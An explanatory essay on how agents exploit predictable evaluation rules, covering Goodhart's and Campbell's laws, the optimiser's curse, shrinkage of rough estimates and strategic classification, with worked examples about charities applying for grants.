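# How predictable evaluation rules are exploited, and how randomising and hedging defend against it

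## Judging by a rule that others can predict

Many decisions about people and organisations rely on a measurable proxy for something the decision-maker cannot observe. Lenders use credit scores because they cannot know in advance who will repay a loan, and universities use exam marks because they cannot know how an applicant will do in three years of study. A proxy is useful as long as it moves together with what it stands for. That link can weaken once people learn how the assessor calculates the proxy, because some will find ways to raise their score without changing anything else. Economists, game theorists, lawyers and computer scientists have studied this problem and the defences against it, which include giving the proxy less weight, checking a random sample of cases and leaving part of the decision to chance.

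### The parts of the problem

Suppose a foundation wants to support the charity that will teach the most children to read, but cannot know which one that is. So it publishes an application form with points for the number of children enrolled, staff qualifications and letters of support from local schools, and promises £50,000 to the charity with the highest total.

The foundation here is the *evaluator*, the person or body that scores, selects, pays or inspects others. The charities are the *agents*, which are assessed by the evaluator and can respond to how it assesses them. The *target* is what the foundation cares about, which is children learning to read. The *proxy* is the total on the form, a measurable quantity that the foundation uses in place of the target. The *decision rule* turns the proxy into a decision, in this case to fund the charity with the highest total. Other authors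 may call an evaluator a "principal" or a "regulator", and a proxy a "metric".

The foundation fixes the rule, the charities learn it, and they respond, perhaps by asking every head teacher in town for a letter. The foundation then adds up the points on forms that its own rule has helped to shape. This differs from ordinary prediction. A meteorologist who finds that falling pressure precedes rain can publish the finding and still rely on it the next day, because publishing it doesn't change the weather. The foundation may have noticed, in years when nobody knew that letters counted, that charities with many letters taught more children. Once the rule is published, letters also arrive from charities that merely asked for them, so the number of letters becomes a less reliable sign of how many children a charity teaches.

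The cycle of exploiting a rule and fixing it can repeat. *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* (Cofone and Strandburg, 2026) cites research by Mareike Möhlmann and colleagues on Uber drivers who organised in online communities to game the company's system. Uber found some of the loopholes and kept changing the system to close them.

An agent's *best response* is the action that serves it best, given the decision rule. Suppose a letter-writing campaign costs a charity £1,000 in staff time and raises its chance of winning the £50,000 grant from 20 to 30 per cent. The extra ten percentage points increase the expected grant by £5,000, so the campaign is worth running even if the charity's director thinks letters are a silly way to judge a reading programme, and it need not involve any dishonesty.

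*Commitment* is the ability to announce a rule and keep to it even when departing from it would later look better. Suppose the winning form arrives with forty near-identical letters attached, and the foundation would now prefer to ignore them. A foundation that can commit pays the charity anyway. Otherwise, charities will respond to their guess about what the foundation will really do, rather than to the announced rule. Commitment seems to hurt the foundation in this case, but evaluators also need it to make their threats work. A foundation that promises to visit one grantee in ten, and then finds the visits too expensive, will not deter anyone for long.

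An evaluator can also commit to a *randomised rule*, which it draws by chance from a set of rules. The foundation might announce that after the deadline it will roll a die and count only one of the form's three sections. Charities may know that each section has a one-in-three chance of counting, but they can't know which one will count while they are filling in the form. With a *secret rule*, the foundation instead chooses a section in advance without announcing it, so a charity with a friend on the staff can find out which section counts.

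### Goodhart's law and Campbell's law

In 1975 Charles Goodhart, then an adviser at the Bank of England, told a conference in Sydney that a pattern found in past data "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". This became the best-known remark about proxies that fail when used. As he recounts in *Goodhart's law* (2018), central banks had begun in the early 1970s to set targets for the growth of the money stock to control inflation. Each chose the measure of money that had until then shown the most stable relationship with national income. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down, and the breakdown seemed worst for the measures the banks had chosen. Goodhart meant his remark as a "humorous, throwaway line", based on limited observation and no deeper analysis.

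A teaching dialogue from Lancaster University illustrates the idea with policy-makers who try to slow population growth by restricting the sale of rings. Couples marry without rings, and have children whether or not they marry.

The British episode shows what Goodhart meant. In 1971 the Bank of England replaced direct ceilings on bank lending with market methods of control. The official yardstick was M3, a broad measure of money that includes bank deposits. *Competition and Credit Control* (Goodhart, 2014) reports that M3 grew at an annual rate of almost 30 per cent over six months of 1973, well above the forecast. Banks were competing so hard for deposits that they at times paid more interest on deposits than they charged on loans. A company could then profit by borrowing money and depositing it again, which raised M3 but had little effect on the real economy. Officials called this the merry-go-round,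 and an official study at the time attributed perhaps a third of the forecasting error to it. The Bank made the problem worse when it required banks to lodge special deposits, because this further narrowed the gap between the two interest rates. M1, a measure that got less official attention, stayed close to what earlier statistical work had predicted.

This evidence is only suggestive, because the pressure of control was one of several influences. The Bank had abolished a banking cartel at the same time as the ceilings, and the government was pushing for rapid growth. The companies on the merry-go-round were also trying to make a profit, not to fool the Bank. Goodhart's law in its original sense therefore concerns a correlation that breaks down when someone tries to use it for control, even if nobody cheats. The best-known version today is the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's, from 1997: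 "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Her claim is stronger than Goodhart's, because he described only a tendency.

Unlike the slogan, Goodhart's later account also covers the evaluators' motives. Authorities that have set a target want to show that they met it, so they may do nothing when they notice that the people they regulate are manipulating the result.

Donald Campbell, an American social scientist, reached a similar view in the same period by studying government programmes. Under Campbell's law, the more people rely on a quantitative indicator for social decisions, the more pressure there will be to corrupt it, and the more it will distort the processes it should monitor. In Texarkana, contractors whose pay depended on test gains taught the pupils answers to questions on the final test. This corrupted the indicator, because the scores no longer measured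 what they had learned, and distorted the schooling, because lesson time went into memorising a few answers.

In *Building less-flawed metrics*, Manheim (2023) writes that Campbell saw participants exploiting metrics, while Goodhart saw an inference about a system fail when the rules changed. Manheim thinks Campbell probably came first. Campbell's law is the closer fit for how people exploit predictable rules, although both ideas are now known by Goodhart's name.

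### Four ways in which a proxy fails

The name "Goodhart's law" now covers several different failures, so Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) sorted them by mechanism into four types in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*. Manheim's follow-up post, *(Some?) Possible Multi-Agent Goodhart Interactions*, illustrates three of the four with the correlation between height and basketball skill.

- Regressional failure: whoever selects the highest proxy also selects for the chance error in it, so the tallest player is unlikely to be the best one.
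- Extremal failure: the relationship between proxy and target may not hold at extreme values, and the tallest man on record, at 8 feet 11 inches, needed leg braces to walk.
- Causal failure: an intervention can move one of two correlated things and leave the other where it was, so that practising basketball makes nobody taller.
- Adversarial failure: somebody with different aims exploits the gap between proxy and target, as a player would who put lifts in his shoes because he knew that a coach was choosing by height.

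The adversarial type differs from the rest because it involves a second agent. *A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems* (2026) describes the classification as separating benign drift in a proxy from optimisation that seeks out the gap between the proxy and the goal. This slightly oversimplifies Manheim and Garrabrant's scheme, in which the adversary works through the other mechanisms. An agent can add to the chance error, push the proxy into an extreme range, or intervene on its causes. A weakness that would have done the evaluator little harm by chance does much more when someone looks for it.

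Sometimes the evaluator creates the adversary by offering a reward. In the standard story, which may not be true, British officials in colonial India paid for dead cobras and found that people had begun to breed them. But an agent with aims of its own can exploit a rule even if the evaluator offers it nothing, and Manheim and Garrabrant give a small model of this. The evaluator's score is *M = G + X*, where *G* is the target and *X* is something irrelevant that adds to the score. The agent, which might be a consultancy deciding which charities to help with their applications, has seen the formula and moves before the evaluator selects. It picks cases in which its own goal multiplied by *X* is large.

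In the simplest version, *X* and the agent's goal are each either +1 or −1, with all four combinations equally common, and *G* is the same for every case. The agent picks the cases where the product of *X* and its goal is +1, which means both are +1 or both are −1. Its goal averages zero among these cases, so it has gained nothing yet. The evaluator then keeps the high scores, which are the cases where *X* is +1. In every case that survives both rounds, the agent's goal is therefore also +1. The consultancy gets the winners it wanted without changing any scores, because it knew the foundation would keep the high ones.

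### Error, improvement and gaming

A proxy can differ from its target without anybody having exploited the gap. For example, a charity whose volunteers have taught reading for forty years but hold no certificates would score badly on staff qualifications. The score would be wrong, but this would be an honest error, because nobody had done anything in response to the rule.

Other charities do respond, some of them in ways the foundation wants. A charity that hires trained teachers gains points and also teaches more children to read, so the proxy and the target rise together. *Gaming* means raising the proxy without a matching rise in the target, for instance by enrolling children who will never attend. The same rule can prompt both kinds of response. Manheim imagines a teacher who notices that students who ask questions learn more, then announces that part of the grade will depend on the number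 of questions asked. Some of the new questions may help, but students will ask many of them only to raise their grades, which takes up class time that could have been spent learning.

If the forty-year volunteers sit an easy exam and collect their certificates, their score rises but their teaching does not change. This is gaming on the bare definition. Cofone and Strandburg exclude it because, for them, gaming makes people look more eligible than they are, and these volunteers only look as good as they always were. Their exclusion seems right, but it means that an observer who sees only the form cannot tell whether a higher score is accurate or deceptive.

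Cofone and Strandburg argue that gaming wastes agents' time and money and also makes the proxy less informative, so that some rewards go to the undeserving. The first harm can occur without the second. If every charity runs the same letter campaign and gains the same number of points, the ranking stays the same and only staff time is lost. The grant may go to the wrong charity if only one of them runs the campaign.

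### What exploitation requires

Exploitation requires four conditions at once. There must be a gap between the proxy and the target. The agent must know enough about the rule to see which changes would be rewarded, and it must have some means of moving the proxy. Finally, the gain must exceed the *gaming cost*, which is what the agent must spend to move the proxy by a given amount. The letter campaign's gain exceeded its cost by £4,000. If the campaign had cost £6,000, it would have failed this last condition, and even a charity that understood the form perfectly would not have run it.

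Cofone and Strandburg arrive at a similar list by asking when disclosing a rule makes gaming a serious threat. The proxy must be imperfect, people must be able to change the features it uses, the change must take little enough money or effort, and it must improve the proxy without improving true eligibility. Their list omits knowledge of the rule only because they are asking about disclosure. They conclude that the threat is narrower than officials tend to claim. A close proxy is usually hard to game because it tends to be causally linked to the target. Even a poor proxy can be fairly safe if it depends on things people cannot change, such as age or a past criminal record, although people sometimes misreport these. If a rule combines many variables in a complicated way, an agent may read all of it and still not see what to change.

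Each of the usual defences works on one or more of these conditions. Combining several measures can narrow the gap and make the total harder to move. Secret and randomised rules limit what agents know when they act. Inspections backed by penalties raise the expected loss from a false entry, and giving the proxy less weight reduces the gain from inflating it. Manheim, who also suggests choosing the metric after the fact, expects that academics seeking tenure would distort the measures less if they did not know which ones the committee would use, but sees obvious problems of fairness and transparency in withholding this information. Secrecy also creates a practical problem, because the charity with the uncertified volunteers can correct its score only if somebody tells it that certificates count.

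## Choosing the highest estimate, and who profits from it

An evaluator who picks the option with the highest score tends to overrate it, even if nobody has tried to influence the scores. James Smith and Robert Winkler named this the *optimiser's curse* in 2006, and it is a case of what Manheim and Garrabrant call regressional failure. Agents who know that the highest score wins have good reason to enlarge the errors that cause this overrating.

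### Why the winner disappoints

Suppose the foundation asks an analyst to estimate how much good each of three charities would do with the grant. All three would in fact do as much good as an average charity, which is scored as zero. The analyst's estimates are *unbiased*, meaning they would be right on average if she repeated the work many times. Each estimate still contains an error, which follows a normal distribution (a bell curve) with a standard deviation of 1, so about two-thirds of the errors lie between −1 and +1.

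Each of these estimates averages zero, but the highest of the three averages 0.85, because the foundation picks the one with the highest error. It expects 0.85 on average and gets zero, so its expected disappointment is 0.85. That figure is 0.56 with two options, 1.03 with four and 1.54 with ten, according to Smith and Winkler's results, which Ben-Haim reproduces in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (2019). With thirty options it is about 2, according to a textbook passage that Luke Muehlhauser quotes in *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* (2011).

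The curse does not depend on bell curves or on equally good options. Write *V* for an estimate and *μ* for a true value, and let *i* be the option with the highest estimate and *j* the option that is truly best. Then

*V*ᵢ − *μ*ᵢ ≥ *V*ᵢ − *μ*ⱼ ≥ *V*ⱼ − *μ*ⱼ

The first step holds because no true value exceeds *μ*ⱼ, and the second because no estimate exceeds *V*ᵢ. The last term averages zero because the estimates are unbiased, so the first term, the disappointment, averages at least zero.

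The disappointment is smaller when the charities differ in true value. If the three true values are −1, 0 and +1, it falls from 0.85 to 0.22, and the foundation finds the best charity 73 per cent of the time. Shared errors also reduce it. If the analyst overrates the benefit of learning to read, she overrates every reading charity, so none gains an advantage over the other reading charities.

An option can fall short of its estimate and still have been the right choice. In the three-way tie, the foundation lost nothing by funding the winner, because the other two were no better. *Valuing Winners* (2026) distinguishes overestimating the winner from failing to pick the best option, and shows that the right correction depends on which of these the decision-maker wants to avoid. When all the estimates are equally noisy, marking them down by the same proportion leaves their order unchanged.

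Choosing the highest estimate can mean choosing a worse option when some estimates are noisier than others. A reader's comment on Muehlhauser's post gives an example with ten boxes of gold coins. One box is correctly labelled 50. The other nine hold 45 coins each, but their labels can be wrong by up to 20 in either direction, and the highest is 60. Anyone who trusts the labels picks the box labelled 60 and gets 45 coins instead of 50.

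Auctions have a similar problem, the *winner's curse*, in which the highest bidder is often the one who most overestimated the item's value. *Decision System Engineering* (2026) cites a review of classroom auctions in which the average winning bid for a jar worth $8.00 was $10.01. The review also covers Alaska's 1969 sale of oil leases, where the winning bids totalled $900 million and the second-highest bids only $370 million. The classroom auctions are clearer evidence because the experimenters knew the jar's value, while an oil company may have had its own reasons for bidding high.

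### When the options belong to people who know the rule

Unlike the boxes of coins, charities often have some influence over how others measure them. A charity that knows the highest estimate will win can profit from the curse without lying.

One way for a charity to raise its chance of winning is to be harder to measure. Suppose one of the three equal charities offers results from a small pilot programme while the others offer results from large ones, so that its error has a standard deviation of 2 instead of 1. Its estimate is still unbiased, but its chance of winning rises from 33 to 40 per cent. Among thirty equal charities, the same change raises its chance from 3 to about 16 per cent, because only an extreme score can win against so many others. The small pilot is probably cheaper as well.

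Other selection rules have the same weakness. According to *Decision System Engineering*, a minimum raw score admits too many members of the group with noisier scores, and the members it admits from that group are worse. *A normative theory of luck* (2023) describes a 1991 model by the organisation theorist James March, in which winning under intense competition takes excessive risk rather than merit. An agent who gambles on an extreme result makes its real performance more variable, just as the charity's small pilot made its estimate more variable.

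A charity can also inflate its own estimate by analysing its results in ten ways and submitting the most flattering. Its estimate will then average 1.54 even though its true value is zero. If all three charities do this, the foundation sees three estimates but is in effect choosing among thirty, and its expected disappointment rises from 0.85 to about 2. These figures assume that the ten analyses have independent errors. Ten analyses of the same data would share much of their error, so the gain would be smaller, but the foundation could not tell how much smaller without knowing about the discarded analyses.

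### The reward for disclosing little

Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell, described a third way to profit in GiveWell's *Why we can't take expected value estimates literally (even when they're unbiased)* (2011). He was criticising donors who use a formula with many guessed inputs to estimate the good a charity does per dollar, and then give to the charity with the highest estimate. He thought this method, which he called "explicit expected value" decision-making, was flawed because it ranks charities by the size of their estimates and ignores how well-grounded those estimates are.

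Karnofsky argued that if most donors gave this way, a charity would do best to announce that it worked on whichever programme had the highest theoretical value, and to disclose nothing that might show it was achieving less. Suppose research suggests that a reading programme teaches ten children per £1,000. One charity running the programme publishes records showing that it teaches six. Another teaches four but publishes nothing, so a donor who relies on the formula credits it with ten and funds it instead of the first.

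Karnofsky's example came from an exchange with Will Crouch of Giving What We Can, a group that encourages people to donate to effective charities. Deworm the World, a charity, spent about 74 per cent of its money on deworming programmes, and Crouch proposed assuming that the rest was wasted. The cost of a year of healthy life then rose only from $3.40 to $4.60, which was still very good, so he thought donors could recommend the charity without first answering questions about its advocacy work. Toby Ord, replying for Giving What We Can in the comments, defended this as a lower bound on cost-effectiveness. The bound is valid if the $3.40 is right, but that figure was an estimate for deworming in general. Donors who accept this argument give a charity little incentive to explain what it does with the other 26 per cent.

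Ord also thought that Karnofsky had confused choosing the option with the highest expected value with calculating that value badly. He accepted that raw estimates need adjusting, and said that his group already adjusted them informally. This seems right, since a donor who calculated properly would ask why the second charity had published nothing, and would lower its estimate. But Karnofsky's point about incentives still applies to anyone who uses the raw figures, although he had no data on whether charities behave this way.

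*Pascal's mugging* is the extreme case. A stranger demands $10 and threatens to harm some enormous number of people by magic if he doesn't get it. The target thinks the threat is almost certainly empty, but not impossible. However small the probability, some number of victims is large enough for the expected harm of refusing to outweigh the $10. The mugger chooses that number and can add another zero without effort. In the terms of the previous section, his gaming cost is zero and his reward has no upper limit.

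### Marking down rough estimates

Karnofsky's remedy starts from restaurant reviews. Most people would trust an average of 4.75 stars from 200 reviews more than an average of 5 stars from three. BeerAdvocate, a website that ranks beers, applied the same intuition by treating every beer as if it had ten extra reviews at the site's average score, which was then 3.66. A beer with a single five-star review scored 3.78, and a beer with a hundred scored 4.88.

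Statisticians call this *shrinkage*. The evaluator begins with a *prior*, which is a distribution that describes what it expected before it saw the estimate, and then pulls the estimate towards the prior. The less reliable the estimate, the harder the pull. If the prior and the error both follow normal distributions, Bayes' rule gives an average of the two means, each weighted by the inverse of its variance (the square of its standard deviation). Take a prior with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and a claim of *X* whose error has a standard deviation of *s*. The claim is then worth

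(0 × 1 + *X* × 1/*s*²) ÷ (1 + 1/*s*²) = *X*/(1 + *s*²)

Karnofsky supposed that the error in an extravagant claim is as large as the claim itself. Setting *s* equal to *X* makes the claim worth *X*/(*X*² + 1), so a claim of 1 is worth 0.5, a claim of 10 is worth 0.099 and a claim of 100 is worth 0.01. The weight on the claim shrinks roughly with the square of *X*, which is faster than the claim grows, so a mugger who multiplies his threat by ten makes it less persuasive.

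A flat discount does not have this effect. Karnofsky had seen donors respond to estimates that looked too optimistic by cutting them to 20, 10 or 1 per cent of their value. He also imagined a donor who allows for a 99.99 per cent chance that the estimate is completely wrong. Even this donor's discounted estimate, a ten-thousandth of *X*, grows with *X*. At a claim of 100, this discount and the formula give almost the same answer, and for anything larger the discount gives the higher value.

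The result depends on the shape of the prior. Under a normal distribution, values far from the centre are practically impossible, and Ord objected that neither it nor its usual substitute, the log-normal, fits a case like the mugging. If very large effects are rare, but less rare than a normal distribution implies, a larger claim need not be worth less. This objection undermines the exact curve, but not the general lesson that rough estimates deserve a heavier discount.

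### An agent who knows the correction

Suppose the mugger, or a charity, learns that the evaluator uses the formula. Making a larger claim no longer helps, since a claim whose error equals its size can never be worth more than 0.5. But making the error look smaller than it is does help. A claim of 10 that appears to have an error of 1 is worth 10/(1 + 1) = 5, about fifty times as much as the same claim with its true error of 10.

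| Claim | Flat discount of 99.99% | Shrinkage, error as large as the claim | Shrinkage, apparent error of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0001 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 0.001 | 0.099 | 5 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 50 |
| 10,000 | 1 | 0.0001 | 5,000 |

The last column has no upper limit. An agent that can make its error look like 1 gets credit for half of whatever it claims, so the mugger can again succeed by making a large enough claim.

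A charity can easily fake precision. It can leave doubtful assumptions out of its report, or print a narrow margin of error that covers only the sampling of pupils. It can also commission a hundred reports from the same data. If each has an error of 10 and the evaluator treats them as independent, their average appears to have an error of 10/√100 = 1. Karnofsky gave more weight to conclusions supported by several lines of analysis, but only if those lines were as unrelated as possible. An agent who supplies all the analyses has an incentive to make them look more independent than they are.

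An evaluator could notice that something is wrong, because if the prior and the stated error were both correct, an estimate of 10 or more would turn up less than once in a trillion cases. The stated error is much more likely to be false. An agent who made a more modest claim would escape this check. A claim of 3 with an apparent error of 1 is worth 1.5, three times the most that a rough claim can be worth. Honest charities would produce estimates of 3 or more about once in sixty applications, so a foundation with several hundred applicants would expect to see a few.

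Shrinkage therefore addresses Karnofsky's complaint about secretive charities only if the evaluator estimates the error independently. If it treats missing details as a source of error, it will mark down a charity that publishes nothing. But if it copies the margin of error from the application form, the charity can misreport that number as well as its estimate.

### Errors that depend on the rule

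Smith and Winkler's own version of the correction, which Muehlhauser quotes, requires two distributions. The first is the prior on the true values. The second describes the estimates' accuracy by giving the chance of each estimate for any given true value. The calculation treats this second distribution as a fixed property of the measuring process, unaffected by what the evaluator does with the estimates.

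It is often reasonable to assume that the options being compared do not respond to how they are evaluated. *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (Mudd, Zaidi and colleagues, 2026) applies shrinkage to online experiments at Meta, in which the company tries a change on some users and launches it if the results look good. The method uses a prior based on data from the company's experiments, and it reduced the bias more than existing methods did. The 
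performance of a new button does not depend on how Meta will analyse the results, although the team that designed the button might learn how the analysis works and act differently because of it.

Charities can respond by inflating their estimates. Suppose their true values and their errors both have a standard deviation of 1. The foundation then halves every estimate, and correctly values an estimate of 2 at 1. Now half of the charities, good and bad alike, learn the rule and add 2 to their estimates. An estimate of 2 may now be honest, or it may be an inflated 0. Honest estimates of 0 are about 2.7 times as common as honest estimates of 2, so 73 per cent of the charities reporting a 2 have inflated it. The true values of these charities average 0 and those of the honest ones average 1, so the whole group averages 0.27, but the foundation's formula still values each charity at 1.

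The foundation did its arithmetic correctly, but it measured the errors before anyone knew the rule, and charities' responses to the rule then changed those errors. It could collect new data and shrink the estimates further, but this would change how much charities gain from inflating, and so change the errors again. Choosing the weight on a score to reduce the gaming itself requires a different calculation that includes how agents respond.

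### Where the prior comes from

A more basic objection is that evaluators often have no usable prior. Ben-Haim raises it in his notes right after presenting Smith and Winkler's solution, asking where the distributions come from. Chris Smith, a former GiveWell analyst, argued the point at length in Coverage Critic's *The Optimizer's Curse & Wrong-Way Reductions* (2019). He accepts that the Bayesian correction may work very well for an organisation with many past estimates and precise measurements of what happened afterwards. Most philanthropy has no such records, and many of the causes that interest donors are new.

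Smith borrows the term *wrong-way reduction* from the writer David Chapman for replacing a hard problem with an apparently simple solution that proves even more troublesome, usually because it requires something nobody has. Smith thinks Bayesian corrections become wrong-way reductions when donors lack the data to build a prior. He argues that assuming all outcomes are equally likely does not help, because "a state of ignorance is not a probability distribution". He also rejects Karnofsky's suggestion that intuition can supply the prior, because anyone who really had a prior in mind could draw it and do the calculation, yet Karnofsky says that doing so formally is rarely reasonable. Smith would call Karnofsky's method ordinary critical thinking.

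The choice of prior can greatly change the result. David Barry, commenting on the GiveWell post, took an estimate that a deworming charity could save a life for $100 and assumed that this figure described the best 5 per cent of such charities. On that assumption, if the costs of the middle 95 per cent of charities span a factor of 10,000, a typical one needs about $4,500 to save a life. If they span only a factor of ten, it needs $260. Barry thought that GiveWell and Giving What We Can disagreed mainly about this spread. The problem remains even with Meta's data. Mudd, Friedberg and colleagues (2025) warned in an earlier version of their paper that Bayesian analysis may be especially sensitive to the prior when the analyst looks only at selected results.

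Defenders of priors reply that taking an estimate at face value amounts to assuming that the evaluator knew nothing beforehand. Karnofsky similarly argued that ordinary experience of what actions achieve is enough for a rough prior. Defenders also object to Smith's advice to favour options that look good under several different models. The option that passes the most models will have been lucky in some of them, so this method also tends to select overestimated options. That is correct, but it doesn't show that the method does as badly as taking a single estimate at face value. If the models make different mistakes, their errors will partly cancel, and the evaluator can benefit without writing down a prior.

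GiveWell seems to work roughly this way. A reader's comment on *The best cause will disappoint you*, the blogger titotal's 2026 introduction to the curse, quotes GiveWell's policy that cost-effectiveness is the most important input but never the only one. The reader prefers this policy to a formal Bayesian correction.

Ben-Haim offers a method that needs no prior. The evaluator sets a minimum acceptable result, then picks the option whose estimate could be off by the largest multiple of its likely error and still meet that minimum. With a minimum of 1, an estimate of 10 with a likely error of 10 has a margin of (10 − 1)/10, or 0.9, so it loses to an estimate of 3 with a likely error of 1, which has a margin of 2. But if the first agent makes its error look like 1, its margin rises to 9 and it wins, so the method still rewards faked precision.

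### When the best score is a warning

In most of these examples, a higher estimate was still a better sign than a lower one if both were equally reliable. In 2012, Jerker Denrell and Chengwei Liu described how this can fail when the evaluator does not know which scores are reliable. Their simulated game had 50 rounds and five million players, according to The Independent's *Coming second place means you win in the end, according to scientist*. *A normative theory of luck* explains that exceptional success in the model tends to occur in exceptional circumstances, where one success makes the next much more likely. Early luck can then outweigh merit, so the most successful players may be less skilled than those just below them.

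A small calculation shows why. Suppose again that true values have a standard deviation of 1. Half of the charities have reliable estimates, whose errors have a standard deviation of 0.5, and half have unreliable ones, whose errors have a standard deviation of 3. The foundation cannot tell them apart. Among charities with an estimate of 2, about 41 per cent are reliable, and the average true value is 0.78. Among those with an estimate of 4, only about 1 per cent are reliable, because a reliable estimate is almost never that high. Their average true value is 0.43, so the foundation would do better to fund a charity with an estimate of 2.

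Repeated selection can have a similar effect. Denrell, Liu and Le Mens (2017) found in another simple model that the average skill of survivors can first rise and then fall, even when skill is unrelated to willingness to take risks. These results come from models and require reliability to differ widely between candidates. If the foundation could see which estimates were unreliable, it could shrink those more heavily, and among estimates of similar reliability a higher score would again suggest a better candidate.

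An evaluator who distrusts extreme scores also changes what agents aim for. If a charity can inflate its estimate at will and knows that the foundation prefers a 2 to a 4, it will submit a 2.

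## What happens when a pass mark becomes known

The simplest calculation that includes agents' responses is for a pass mark, where the evaluator decides only who passes and each agent decides only whether passing is worth the effort or expense of a higher score. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) turned this into a model that later work builds on. It begins with the finding that children whose parents own more books do better at school. A school could use the number of books to choose its pupils, but parents who heard about this could buy books that nobody reads.

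### A game with two moves

The evaluator moves first and publishes a *classifier*, which is a rule that sorts people into those who pass and those who fail. Write *x* for an agent's true features, such as the number of books a family owns. The classifier *f* gives +1 to features that pass and −1 to features that fail, and *c*(*x*, *y*) is the cost of changing *x* into *y*. The agent sees the rule and then presents the features *y* that maximise

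*f*(*y*) − *c*(*x*, *y*)

Passing instead of failing raises the first term from −1 to +1, so a pass is worth 2 more than a fail. An agent who already passes changes nothing. An agent who would fail makes the lowest-cost change that earns a pass, provided that cost is below 2.

Write Δ(*x*) for the features the agent ends up presenting, and *h*(*x*) for the correct decision about that agent. The evaluator chooses *f* to maximise

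Pr[*h*(*x*) = *f*(Δ(*x*))]

Accuracy here is the probability that the decision about a randomly chosen agent is correct after the agent has responded to the rule. The correct decision depends on the agent's original features, so the model assumes that no response makes anyone more deserving. This leaves out cases such as a charity that hires trained teachers and teaches better as a result. The model also assumes that the evaluator is committed to applying the published rule after agents have responded to it.

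Hardt and colleagues proved that the evaluator can do well when costs have a simple form called separable. In the basic case, every set of features has a cost, and an agent's cost of changing its features is the difference between the cost of what it presents and the cost of what it has. Going from 50 books to 100, for example, costs as much as 50 books. The evaluator can then use the cost of the features an agent presents as its score, and only has to choose the pass mark. The algorithm tries different pass marks on past cases, allows for everyone being able to raise their score by up to 2, and keeps the pass mark with the fewest errors. With enough past cases, its accuracy comes as close as the evaluator likes to the best that any published rule could achieve.

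Even the best rule may work poorly. If books were free, every family could present as many as the school asked for, and no required number would separate the good pupils from the rest. Hardt and colleagues proved that, for costs in general, even finding a nearly optimal rule is NP-hard, so there is no fast method unless P equals NP, which few computer scientists believe. This holds even if the evaluator already knows the correct decision for every person.

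They also tested their method on 7,076 short reviews from Apontador, a Brazilian social network, half of which were labelled as spam. They rated how much a spammer would lose by changing each of 15 features. Adding words was rated low, while removing a web link was rated high because the link is often the point of the message. They then calculated how spammers would respond to their own classifier and to a support vector machine, a standard method that doesn't account for gaming. Their classifier was more accurate with even a small amount of gaming, and it kept this advantage when the ratings it used were partly wrong. This suggests that the method tolerates moderate errors in the ratings, but the researchers chose the ratings themselves and simulated the gaming, so the test can't show how real spammers would react.

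### Moving the bar

Suppose the foundation now offers the same small grant to every charity that reaches a pass mark. The charities' true quality is spread evenly between 0 and 1, and those above 0.5 deserve the grant. An honest score equals true quality, but any charity can inflate its score at a cost proportional to the amount added. Adding 0.2 costs as much as the grant is worth, so no charity adds more than that.

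If the foundation sets the bar at 0.5, every charity with a true quality between 0.3 and 0.5 inflates its score and passes, so the foundation misjudges 20 per cent of all charities. If it raises the bar to 0.7, only charities with a true quality of at least 0.5 can reach it, so the foundation makes no mistakes. But charities between 0.5 and 0.7 now have to inflate their scores to get a grant they deserve.

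Charities spend the same total on gaming whether the bar is at 0.5 or 0.7. Either way, one charity in five is within reach of the bar, and these charities spend half a grant each on average. With the bar at 0.5, all the spending comes from charities that don't deserve to pass, and at 0.7 it all comes from charities that do.

Now suppose that only half of the charities, good and bad alike, can inflate their scores. With the bar at 0.5, the share of charities that pass undeservedly falls to 10 per cent of the total. With the bar at 0.7, the charities that can inflate their scores are all judged correctly, but the honest ones between 0.5 and 0.7, also 10 per cent of the total, fail. At a bar of *b* between 0.5 and 0.7, the wrong passes make up half of (0.7 − *b*) and the wrong fails half of (*b* − 0.5), which always add up to 10 per cent. A bar outside this range produces more errors.

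| Bar | Everyone can game: wrongly pass | Everyone can game: wrongly fail | Half can game: wrongly pass | Half can game: wrongly fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 20% | 0% | 10% | 0% |
| 0.6 | 10% | 0% | 5% | 5% |
| 0.7 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 10% |

If every charity can inflate its score by the same amount, the foundation can correct for this by raising the bar by that amount. But charities may differ in *gaming ability*, meaning how far each can move its score for a given reward. The right correction for one charity is then wrong for another, so the foundation loses information it needs and can't avoid mistakes. If half the charities can add 0.2 to their scores and the other half 0.1, the smallest possible error is 5 per cent. There is less gaming in this case than if every charity could add 0.2, but the unavoidable error is larger because it depends on the difference between the two groups.

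Even if every charity can inflate its score by the same amount, the foundation can't always correct for this by raising the bar, because the scale may have a maximum. If every charity could add 0.6, the foundation would need a bar of 1.1 on a scale that stops at 1. With the bar at 1, charities whose true scores are between 0.4 and 0.5 would still pass wrongly.

The foundation may also be tempted to break its own rule. When half of the charities can game and the bar is at 0.7, any charity that scores between 0.5 and 0.7 must be honest and deserving, since a gamer of the same quality would have raised its score to 0.7. The foundation could work this out and pass these charities, but next year's gamers would then aim for 0.5. A published rule need not have a single bar, and can leave some decisions to chance.

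### Who pays for a stricter bar

Milli, Miller and colleagues (2018), in *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification*, objected that researchers had looked at the problem only from the evaluator's side. They defined the *social burden* of a rule as the minimum that each person who deserves to pass would have to spend to do so, averaged over all such people. In the example where everyone can game the rule, the burden is zero with the pass mark at 0.5, 5 per cent of the grant at 0.6, and 20 per cent at 0.7.

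Milli and colleagues proved that this pattern holds whenever it is harder to look more deserving. Any rule that is more accurate than one that ignores gaming also imposes a larger burden, and the most accurate rule imposes the largest burden of any rule worth considering. They think evaluators should often choose a rule between these two. One of their examples is an aid organisation after a natural disaster. The people most in need may have the least to spend on proving it, but false claims use up scarce supplies.

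An evaluator that cannot commit to a bar may end up with a lower one. Milli and colleagues showed that it can settle on any bar within a certain range, and that the strictest bar in that range is the most accurate. In the example, the range starts at 0.6, where half of the charities that have climbed to the bar deserve to pass. If the bar were lower, most of those charities would be undeserving, and the foundation would want to turn them away.

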